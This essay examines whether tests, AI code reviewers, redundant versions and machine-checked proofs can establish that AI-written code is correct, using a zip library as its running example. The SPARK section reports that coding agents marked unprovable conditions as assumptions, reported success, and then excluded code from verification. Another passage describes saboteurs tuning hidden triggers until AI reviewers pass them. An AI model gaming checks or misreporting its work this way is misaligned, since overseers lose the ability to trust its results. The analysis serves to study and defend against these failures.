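Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that accepts many programs that break the rules of C, such as ones that try to do arithmetic on a whole record of data. Csmith and YARPGen would not reveal this fault because they generate only valid programs. A zip library that follows "../" out of the user's folder has a similar fault, which tests with harmless archives would never expose.

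### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a program fails on a share p of all inputs. The chance that it works on all of n independent, randomly chosen inputs is (1 − p)^n. If p is 3/n, this chance is close to e^−3, or about 5%, and it is even lower if p is higher. After n runs without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

A million runs without a failure put the limit at 3 failures in a million, and Regehr's 200,000 put it at 15 in a million. Those limits are low enough for many purposes. But if 100 million people each opened one archive a day with a library that had passed a million tests, up to 300 of them could still see a failure every day.

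The calculation assumes that testers draw inputs from the same mix that users will supply. Regehr's result applies to the kinds of programs his tools generate, which use only part of C. Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. The count restarts whenever the program changes, which matters for agents that release new versions several times a day.

Engineers can't establish very low failure rates by testing. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

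Meeting even an easy failure-rate target gives little protection against a saboteur whose code misbehaves on just one 64-bit number. The limit of 3 failures in a million runs is still correct for random numbers, where the failure rate is only 2^−64. But the attacker will send that one number every time. To lower the limit to 2^−64, testers would need 3 × 2^64 clean runs, which would take about 1.8 million years at a million runs per second.

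### Property-based testing and fuzzing

Testers can do much better than picking inputs blindly. An ordinary test pairs one input with one expected result. In property-based testing, a programmer or agent writes a rule that every result must obey, and a tool generates inputs to find one that breaks the rule. When it finds one, it tries simpler versions of that input until it has a short example for someone to study.

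One rule for the zip library could be that packing a folder and then unpacking it gives back the same files. Another could be that the library never writes a file outside the chosen folder. Testing the second rule would expose the "../" flaw, but only if the tool generates names containing that sequence. Three random bytes match "../" about once in 16.8 million (2^24) attempts. Good generators therefore build names from pieces likely to cause trouble, such as dots and slashes, and somebody has to think of those pieces.

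Fuzzing needs less guidance. A fuzzer starts with sample inputs, such as ordinary archives, changes them at random and runs the program on the results. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches a new part and change it further, so the search gradually gets deeper into the program.

A fuzzer that tracks which code each input reaches can easily find some very rare triggers. If a program compares a 64-bit number one byte at a time and stops at the first difference, each correct byte takes the fuzzer a little further into the code. The fuzzer can then find the eight bytes separately, in about 2,000 guesses (8 × 256) instead of 2^64. If the program compares all eight bytes at once, a partly correct guess looks the same as a wrong one. Some fuzzers get around this by copying the values that the program compares. But a saboteur can store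 only a hash of the number and have the program compare it with the hash of the input, so that the number itself appears nowhere in the code.

Fuzzers detect crashes easily, but a library that writes a file to the wrong folder keeps running. To catch such errors, testers can combine fuzzing with rules like those above. They can also use differential testing, which compares two programs' results. Csmith relies on this method, but YARPGen doesn't need a second compiler because it computes the correct answer for each program it generates.

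### How many defects AI reviewers find

Reading the code can catch things that testing can't, because a reader can suspect a strange hash comparison without knowing which number triggers it. Many organisations in LeadDev's survey already leave some of this reading to AI.

In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), Pereira, Sinha and colleagues measured how often AI reviewers notice real bugs. They took 174 bugs that programmers had later fixed in 11 open-source Python projects, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI systems review those pull requests. The two best systems found about a third of the bugs, and nearly half of the most serious ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments sounded would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

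The bugs in this test had already got past whatever reviews and tests the projects used, so they were probably harder to spot than those behind Jones's figure of 50% for informal human review. However, Pereira and colleagues had used an AI model to remove bugs that it classified as impossible to recognise from the code alone, which made the test easier. The strongest model they tried was GPT-5.2, and newer ones may do better. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide alone what to merge.

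AI reviewers' results on artificial examples are a poor guide to their performance on real projects. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of bugs a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are right. A perfect score is 1. Five models scored 0.847 on artificial samples and 0.066 on real pull requests. Scores were also 15 times as high for small changes as for large ones, so teams that rely on AI review should probably have their coding agents submit small changes.

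AI reviewers do very well when the program is short and its requirements are spelled out. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six recent models on short Python and Java programs with written requirements. The models accepted about 1% of the faulty programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. Farrag cites a similar study of hardware designs in which twelve models rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct designs.

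Farrag was repeating an earlier study that had found far more false alarms, partly because its tests were faulty. For one group of programs, the earlier study's code defined the checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded properly would pass. Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed even a stricter check, so the AI reviewers had been right to object to them.

A false alarm rate of 5.9% can still be a nuisance when most code is correct. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, reviewers with the error rates Farrag reported would flag nearly all 10, plus about 5 correct ones. If only one is faulty, they would flag about 6 correct programs along with it. A human reader can dismiss a false alarm, but an agent may act on it and change correct code. Farrag found that some proposed repairs broke correct programs.

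### Whether a second reviewer helps

A team could add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses a share p of the bugs. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss p² of them. But reviewers tend to miss the same bugs. The correlation r measures this tendency, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones, and the share that both reviewers miss is:

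p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss a fraction p of the bugs and their misses are independent, both miss p² of the bugs. The correlation r between their misses is the excess over p² divided by p(1 − p), the largest excess possible. If each reviewer misses 20% of the bugs and r is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts the missed bugs from 20% to 12%, compared with 4% if the misses were independent.

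Measured correlations between AI models are often in this range. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied nine models that sorted items into categories. The correlation between the errors of two models averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. If the average correlation is r, a panel of k judges is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, or 2.18 for these nine. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

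AI reviewers from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. According to the paper, the models had no publicly known connection. It also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

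With three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs don't tell you how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) recommends measuring this directly, because no method of choosing or voting among the models' answers can produce a right answer when every model is wrong. The models it compared were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but at least one was right on each of 130 difficult science questions. A team could measure this for its own reviewers by planting known bugs in its code and counting how many all of them miss.

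### Programs that fail together

Engineers encountered correlated mistakes long before they used AI. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 versions of a missile-defence program that students at two universities wrote from the same description. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

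The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming could still be useful, but that engineers should not calculate its reliability as if the failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, which wrote 69 versions using 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. When they needed the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through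 all three, which is too big if the triangle has an obtuse angle.

Voting still helped. On average, single versions failed on 387 inputs and groups of three failed on 131. However, one very bad version caused more than half of the single versions' failures, and the other members of its group could usually outvote it. The improvement would probably have been smaller without that version.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. These experiments tested writing code rather than reviewing it, but they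 suggest that a model reviewing its own work will often overlook its own misunderstandings. A different model is probably a better reviewer, though still far from independent.

Voting doesn't remove the need for the impossibly long tests that Butler and Finelli described either. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together in only about 3 runs in a trillion. But engineers would need to run trillions of tests to confirm that the versions are that independent.

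### Flaws that nobody has found yet

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that AI checkers will always leave a long tail of rare security flaws in AI-written code. A large program has far more combinations of inputs, settings and timing than anyone can examine. The most dangerous flaws often need several unusual conditions at once, so they are in code that rarely runs. A checker with a limited budget may find nothing because it never examined that code.

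Attackers can spend as long as they like on one program, and may have a stronger model than its makers did. Livshits adds that code which withstands today's models might not withstand next year's. A saboteur can also privately run the same AI reviewer the project uses and revise his code until it passes, which he couldn't do with a human colleague. Livshits prefers hard rules that control what a model can write, such as one that adds a size check to every access to a block of memory.

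The best reply is Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one bug, and skilled people could find bugs that automated tools could not. It has found no kind of bug that people can discover and the model can't, and has seen no bug that the best human researchers couldn't have found. It concludes that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now find them all.

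Mozilla's own figures also partly support Livshits. Two releases earlier, a search of Firefox by an older Claude model had led to 22 security fixes. That search may have been less thorough, but anyone who had treated it as complete would have missed at least 271 vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many the next model will find. Defenders also have to remove flaws faster than new code adds them, and Mozilla warns that this could become harder if AI-written programs grow too complicated for people to understand.

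The zip library is much easier to search for bugs than a browser, because it is small and can stay the same for years. If it passes extensive tests and reviews by several models, the developer of the email app can be fairly confident that it handles ordinary archives correctly and checks for well-known dangers such as "../" in file names. The developer should have it reviewed again whenever a much stronger model comes out, since attackers can use that model to search the same public code.

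## What does a machine-checked proof establish about a program?

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. A proof can cover every input, including one that a saboteur chose as a trigger, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, and a reviewer can overlook a missing line.

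### A proof about five lines of code

Suppose the zip library adds up the unpacked sizes of the n files in an archive to see whether they will fit on the disk:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + size[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The computer stores the total as a 64-bit number, so a sum that reaches 2^64 starts again from zero. The precondition, which must be true before the code runs, is that the list contains n sizes, none negative, that add up to less than 2^64. The postcondition, which must be true afterwards, is that the total equals the sum of all n sizes.

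Nobody can try every possible list, so the proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the computer reaches the top of the loop. In this case, i is at most n, and the total is the sum of the first i sizes. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, i and the total are both 0. The sum of no sizes is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds and i is less than n, the code adds the next size and raises i by one. The invariant then holds for the new i.
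3. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since i is at most n, it must equal n, so the total is the sum of all n sizes.

The loop always stops, because n − i falls by one in each round. The addition never wraps around, because a partial sum can't be larger than the full one.

This argument covers every list that meets the precondition, however long. But an attacker could make an archive whose stated sizes add up to 2^64 + 5. The loop would compute a total of 5, and the library would start unpacking. The proof would still be correct, because such a list breaks the precondition. Verification tools therefore reject any code that uses the loop without first making sure that the precondition holds. Even then, the sizes stated in the archive may be false, and adding them correctly would not give the files' true total size.

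### Solvers and proof assistants

Tools such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK do much of this work automatically. A programmer or an agent writes the conditions and the invariant next to the code. The tool turns each step of the proof into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that checks whether any values can make the formula true. For step 2, the solver searches for values that satisfy the invariant before a round but not after it. If there are none, the step is correct. If the solver finds some, they show the programmer where the proof fails.

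Sometimes the solver runs for hours without an answer. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) complains that programmers learn to write whatever code their solver can handle, and calls the solver "a complex and fickle god". Small edits can also break a working proof. Leonardo de Moura created Z3, a leading solver, before starting Lean in 2013. A presentation by the non-profit that develops the language (Lean, 2026) describes proofs from solvers as too brittle for verifying whole programs.

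Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants. Someone writes the proof as a series of steps, and a small trusted core, confusingly also called a kernel, checks them all. After each step, the assistant displays what remains to be proved. This approach works for almost any property, provided that somebody can find the proof and has the patience to write it out in detail. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* jokes that the field's main strategy was "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students". In *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, CC (2026) describes spending two to three weeks on a one-page proof about voting systems.

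De Moura argues that proof assistants suit AI agents better than solvers do, because an agent can learn more from a list of remaining goals than from a solver's yes or no. But solvers often supply counterexamples as well, and agents have produced large proofs with both kinds of tool. The choice also affects the trusted computing base, since a solver is a much larger program than a proof assistant's kernel.

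### The cheapest proofs

Some properties are desirable in nearly every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for them. Users expect a program not to crash or run forever (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, 2025). They also expect memory safety, which rules out errors such as reading past the end of a block of memory. Many compilers prove simple properties every time they run. A type checker, for instance, can establish that a program never adds a number to a file name, and Rust's compiler also rules out most memory errors.

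If a program tries to read the tenth entry of a list that has only five, C leaves the result undefined, while most newer languages stop the program. SPARK and Lean can instead require a proof that the program will never attempt such a read. ImperialViolet describes a decompressor written in Lean that reads the first byte of certain blocks. Lean required a proof that these blocks were not empty, which took only a few lines because the format gives them a length of exactly one byte. The code behind Heartbleed would have failed this kind of check.

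AdaCore, which develops tools for SPARK, uses "Silver" for a proof that a program has no run-time errors and "Gold" for a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the program computes the right results.

### Letting the producer do the work

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is usually quick. In the 1990s, George Necula used this difference in a method he called proof-carrying code. The user chooses a safety property, and the producer supplies the program with a proof that it has that property. The user's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the user can trust that the program has the property without knowing who made it. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still has the property.

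*Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) applied this idea to code from language models, using a danger that also affects the zip library. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a function that adds a file name to a fixed folder. GPT-4's Python version accepted names containing "../". They then switched to Dafny and gave the path-joining operation a precondition that ruled out such names. GPT-4's first attempt passed Dafny's check and cost about 11 cents.

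This was one small task. GPT-4 also met the requirement by giving its function the same precondition, so any code calling it would have to check the name first. For a complete zip library, the proof would have to extend back to the point where the library reads names from the archive. The user would also have to trust the people who translated "no path traversal" into preconditions, which Kamran and colleagues did by hand.

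### What proofs cost before and after agents

For decades, proving a whole program correct took too much work for almost everyone. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle as of 2009. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code. ImperialViolet adds that the team spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel.

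AI agents have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof about one stage of a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand. The researcher wrote none of the new proof's code, but told the agent what to prove next and explained the reasoning when it got stuck. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026), Kan and Kan reported that an agent had proved all 318 lemmas in a Rocq library. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of them.

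In August, Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. Agents also prove difficult algorithms correct. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) covers more than thirty from the scientific literature, including one for analysing networks that is known to be intricate.

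*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) shows how quickly AI models took on more of the proof work within a single project. At first, the models cited lemmas that didn't exist, so the researchers wrote the core proofs themselves. For a later revision, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 added the theorems about the whole algorithm. The researchers still reviewed every change, but they thought a person only had to check the wording of the theorems.

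Even small models can write some proofs. In *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a model running on one desktop graphics card completed 25 of 26 SPARK tasks with help. Without help it completed none, failing each time because it had not initialised an array.

For a small and well-defined program, finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle. ImperialViolet reports that several models can complete in about 20 minutes a proof that used to be a major piece of work. Larger programs are still hard for the tools to handle. Lean's presentation includes a simple kind of program whose checking time grew faster than its length until the developers built a new framework for such proofs. ImperialViolet also describes an attempt to prove that fast machine code did the same as functions written in Lean, but neither the writer nor the models got beyond tiny examples.

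### A compression library with a proof

The closest real counterpart to the zip library is lean-zip, which agents wrote. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, ran the project with Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in proofs. CC counts about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 merged changes between 19 February and 22 April 2026.

According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, a C library for DEFLATE, the compression method in most zip files. It then ran zlib's existing tests on the new version. Next, it stated and proved theorems about the code. Finally, it started on a faster version, which it was to prove equivalent to the readable one.

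The main theorem is that compressing data at any compression level and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original data. At first, the theorem covered only data smaller than one gibibyte (2^30 bytes), a limit Claude had introduced to make the proof easier. By June, that limit was gone. The caller now chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data that fits within it.

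Before lean-zip, Senjak (2018) wrote a DEFLATE compressor in Coq for a doctoral thesis and gave what appears to be the first proof that decompression reverses it. The thesis also describes trouble with speed and memory use. lean-zip is new mainly because an AI did nearly all the work in two months.

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the round-trip theorem, although they compress nothing. Evidence that lean-zip can read other programs' files has to come from elsewhere, such as the zlib tests. A theorem about the format itself would need a formal description of DEFLATE, and Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* points out that the official standard leaves some cases open.

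The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker's archive can contain anything. And because the theorem is about compressed data rather than zip archives, it doesn't cover file names or where the library writes the files.

### What the fuzzers found

Kiran Gopinathan, a researcher in programming languages, tested lean-zip for *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library so that the AI agent testing it wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. The agent, again Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 malicious files based on known flaws in zlib.

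In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. They did find two other bugs.

One error was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. When a program requests n bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte zip file was enough to trigger the error. Every version of Lean 4 had it until the developers fixed it on 14 April, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

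The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's list of files. Nobody had written any theorems about this part. It tried to reserve as much memory as the list stated without checking the size, so a tiny archive with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the real size of the file.

Both bugs were in code the proofs didn't cover, which is good evidence that verification works where people apply it. But the round-trip theorem probably explains little of the absence of memory errors, because Lean prevents most of them in any program. The fuzzers also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output.

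Morrison's project description, which kim-em published in *lean-zip*, lists two further gaps. After the library creates a folder, but before it writes files into it, another program on the same computer could replace the folder with a link to somewhere else. The library also has no built-in limit on total output when it unpacks data piece by piece.

If the zip library came with the same proofs as lean-zip, the developer of the email app could rely on it to restore anything the library had compressed. The proofs would not establish that the library safely handles file names containing "../" or archives that expand to fill the disk.

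### Security software in SPARK

A much larger experiment used a solver instead of a proof assistant. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software in Ada and SPARK, nearly all of it written by AI agents. The software includes encryption methods, programs for secure connections and a messaging app. SPARK's verification tool proved 49,280 conditions. For most of the code, these proofs show only that it has no run-time errors. The agents proved functional correctness for a few components, such as the AES cipher, whose mathematics is simple enough to describe in full.

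A person supervised the agents but wrote no code or proofs. One encryption method took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable version. Using the agents therefore took about one-fortieth of the working time, or one-twentieth including preparation and review. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

The tool accepted several serious mistakes. The SSH standard, which protects remote logins, derives secret keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. An agent swapped the second and third values, and every proof still succeeded because none of the conditions concerned their order. The program completed the opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, because that part didn't depend on the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Another agent wrote an encoder that was correct only for the smallest of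 several security settings. Official test values for the larger settings revealed the error.

The agents also tried to get around the checks. When one could not prove some conditions, it marked them as assumptions, which the tool accepts without proof, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, an agent excluded parts of the code from verification. Philipp could not ban such exclusions, because code that communicates with the operating system needs them. A person therefore had to watch for abuse.

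Two conditions were too hard for the solvers, and the agents proved them in Isabelle.

### Microsoft's cryptographic library

Microsoft's engineers avoid some of these problems by starting from a published standard. SymCrypt is the company's cryptographic library, used in Windows and Azure. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how the company verifies new parts of it:

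1. Engineers write fast code in Rust, as they normally would.
2. A tool called Aeneas translates this code into Lean.
3. Separately, people and agents translate the official standard into Lean, keeping as close as possible to its structure. Reviewers can then compare the two line by line.
4. Agents prove that the translated code gives the same result as the translated standard on every valid input, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

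The translated standard can also run as a program, so engineers test it against official examples. Similar tests would probably have caught the faulty encoder in Philipp's collection.

The agents work only on the proofs, so they have no reason to change the Rust code. People review the translated standard and the main theorems. They must also trust Aeneas and hand-written descriptions of certain processor instructions. Microsoft has published complete proofs for two algorithms, ML-KEM and SHA-3, and test versions of Windows use the verified code. Apple has also published proofs for its versions of ML-KEM and a related algorithm.

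### Whether verified parts make a verified whole

De Moura hopes that developers will eventually rebuild most basic software in this way and combine the parts confidently. He writes that if each component is proved to meet a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". Ordinary tests don't provide this guarantee, since two parts can each pass their tests and still fail together.

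If the postcondition of part A implies the precondition of part B, then anyone who meets A's precondition and runs A followed by B can rely on B's postcondition. Lean's runtime bug shows how useful this could be. The runtime worked only if the number it received was less than 2^64 − 24, but lean-zip passed it whatever number the archive contained. If both parts had had full specifications, nobody could have completed the proof without adding a check.

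But the combination inherits only the properties that the specifications describe. In 2012, Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated CRIME, an attack on websites that compressed data before encrypting it. Compression shortens repeated text, so an attacker who could add guesses to a message containing a secret could watch the message's length and see it shrink when a guess matched part of the secret. A correct compressor and a correct cipher would still have leaked the secret, because neither specification would normally mention length.

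A cipher can also compute the right result but take slightly longer for some keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key. De Moura wants specifications to cover timing as well. Philipp's agents could only test for these differences with measuring tools, and a change of compiler or processor can bring them back.

Proofs also tend to assume that nothing else interferes. Two programs might each be proved to leave enough free space on an empty disk, yet fill it when both run. The same kind of problem arises when another program replaces a folder while lean-zip is unpacking. A proof about the library alone would have to assume that the folder isn't replaced, which only the operating system can ensure.

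Components may also have proofs in different systems. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose foundation is helping to verify the messaging app Signal, describes related code with some proofs in Verus and others in Lean, and says getting them to work together is a challenge. Someone has to show that the two systems' definitions of a valid key, for example, are equivalent.

Most verified code also runs alongside unverified code. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that advertises formal verification. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The companies are in a bitter dispute, but both claims can be true, as similar claims were for lean-zip. CC predicts that attackers will increasingly target the boundaries between verified parts.

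De Moura is therefore right about properties that every component's specification covers, as long as someone also proves that the connections between components are correct. But security often depends on properties that nobody thought to include in the specifications.

### Which programs anyone can specify

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that proofs were about to become much cheaper, and that people would need them before they could stop reviewing AI-written code. He also argued that language models were well suited to writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects invalid ones. He expected culture, rather than technology, to become the limiting factor.

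The first part has largely come true within a year, but it is less clear that verification is becoming mainstream. Most of the examples so far are cryptography, compression, compilers and textbook algorithms, where a standard or a mathematical definition already defines correct behavior. Kleppmann also noted that adoption has been slow partly because much of the harm from bugs falls on users, which gives developers less reason to pay for proofs. This matters less as proofs get cheaper. Verified programs can still be slower, as ImperialViolet's Lean decompressor was ten times slower than the standard program.

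Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to writing the specification. Brun and colleagues explain that this is hard for most software because people often don't know exactly what they want and leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A complete specification can be longer than the program and almost as difficult to check. For some requirements, nobody has a usable definition. Philipp notes, for example, that no proof could establish whether the messaging app's interface looked acceptable.

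De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct version of a program as the specification and having an agent prove that a fast version always gives the same results. This works for sorting a list or decompressing a file, but not for deciding which emails are spam.

Developers can also write a specification that rules out only the most damaging behaviour. For the zip library, two theorems would cover the dangers that most worry the email app's developer. They would state that, for every archive, the library writes only inside the chosen folder and never writes more than a set number of bytes. Both are short enough for a person to read, and today's agents could probably prove them. The first would require an accurate description of how the operating system interprets file names and links, and it would still hold only if no other program moved the folder.

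## Why trust the tools that check the proofs?

An agent could give the developer of the email app a proof that the zip library writes only inside the chosen folder. The proof might be thousands of lines long, so the developer would probably run a proof checker on it instead of reading it. If the checker has a bug, it may accept a proof of something false. Verification is therefore worth the effort only if the checker is much more reliable than the program being verified.

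### Why a small kernel should be enough

Proof assistants are large programs, and their users now add AI agents that search for proofs. *HOL Light*, a presentation about the proof assistant of that name, describes two ways to avoid having to trust all of this. In the de Bruijn approach, the assistant writes out the whole proof and a separate, simpler program checks it. In the LCF approach, the assistant breaks every argument into basic logical steps, which only a small kernel can carry out. HOL Light's kernel has about 500 lines of code.

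With either approach, a mistake outside the trusted core can waste time but can't produce a false theorem. The kernel rejects a nonsensical step whether the agent that proposed it made an error or was trying to cheat.

A mistake inside the kernel is much worse, because a single contradiction can prove anything. Suppose a kernel accepts both a statement P and its opposite. If P is true, then "P is true or the zip library is safe" is also true. But the kernel also accepts that P is false, so the library must be safe. The same argument also proves that the library is unsafe.

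Lean's kernel does more than HOL Light's. According to *What is the kernel?*, it must also work out the types of expressions, compute with them, and decide whether two are equal by definition. It has built-in rules for inductive types too, which are data types such as lists and trees that people define by stating how to build them. Each extra rule is another place for a mistake, and people found several mistakes in the summer of 2026.

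### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: when the number is even, you halve it, and when it is odd, you triple it and add one.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), Kumar had found a bug in Lean and used it to launch his company, which uses a different proof checker.

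Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier found the bugs around lean-zip, reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July. De Moura writes in a postmortem, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour later. They released a repaired version the same day.

The kernel had failed to check part of the definition of certain inductive types. nanoda did, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that a newer version had already fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

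### Other errors found that summer

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026 describe a kernel error that such a program could exploit. Patrick Hulin found the error with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean recommends checking suspicious proofs with a tool called comparator, which processes the file in a sandbox and passes on only the finished proof, as data. This protected users from the error Hulin found but, according to Lean's notes for 28 July, not from the one behind the Collatz proof.

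Lean's notes for 10 August list five soundness bugs, meaning errors that can let a false proof through. They include the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used comparator, unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more errors, found with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime beneath it. According to Lean's notes for 21 August, which also describe the repairs, nanoda rejected the false proofs based on one of the kernel errors but accepted the one based on the other. The runtime error did not affect nanoda because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

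In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that did not involve a kernel error. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of a compiled program, which is faster than having the kernel repeat the calculation. For one operation on text, the compiled program gave a different result from the official definition, and this contradiction could be used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair within five days.

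Anyone who had Lean list the axioms used in the false Fermat proof would have seen an extra one, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Some legitimate proofs also rely on the compiler. Philipp points out that Microsoft's proofs about SymCrypt do so in part, so the kernel does not check everything in them.

AI models helped people find at least six of these errors. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the Collatz proof and the nanoda bug report came so close together because models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

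The errors matter little to most people who use Lean for their own work. According to Lean's notes for 14 September, the three that Selsam reported all need a deliberately constructed input. But someone who receives a proof from an AI agent may well get such an input, especially if the agent's training rewarded it for every proof that Lean accepted. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* says it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the errors it found or some turned up because a model was cheating.

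The damage from a kernel bug is easy to undo, because once developers have fixed the kernel, anyone can use it to recheck old proofs and see which ones fail.

### More kernels, smaller kernels and verified kernels

De Moura's main remedy is to check each proof with several independent kernels. Lean runs a public "arena" where anyone can submit a kernel, and disagreements between kernels reveal bugs. De Moura argues that the Collatz case supports this approach, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. The approach also requires users to keep both kernels up to date.

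The August errors are less encouraging, since one false proof got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda in the same way. In the Collatz case, another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied that part of the design. Like the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, kernels can fail together, though a second kernel still makes a false proof harder to construct.

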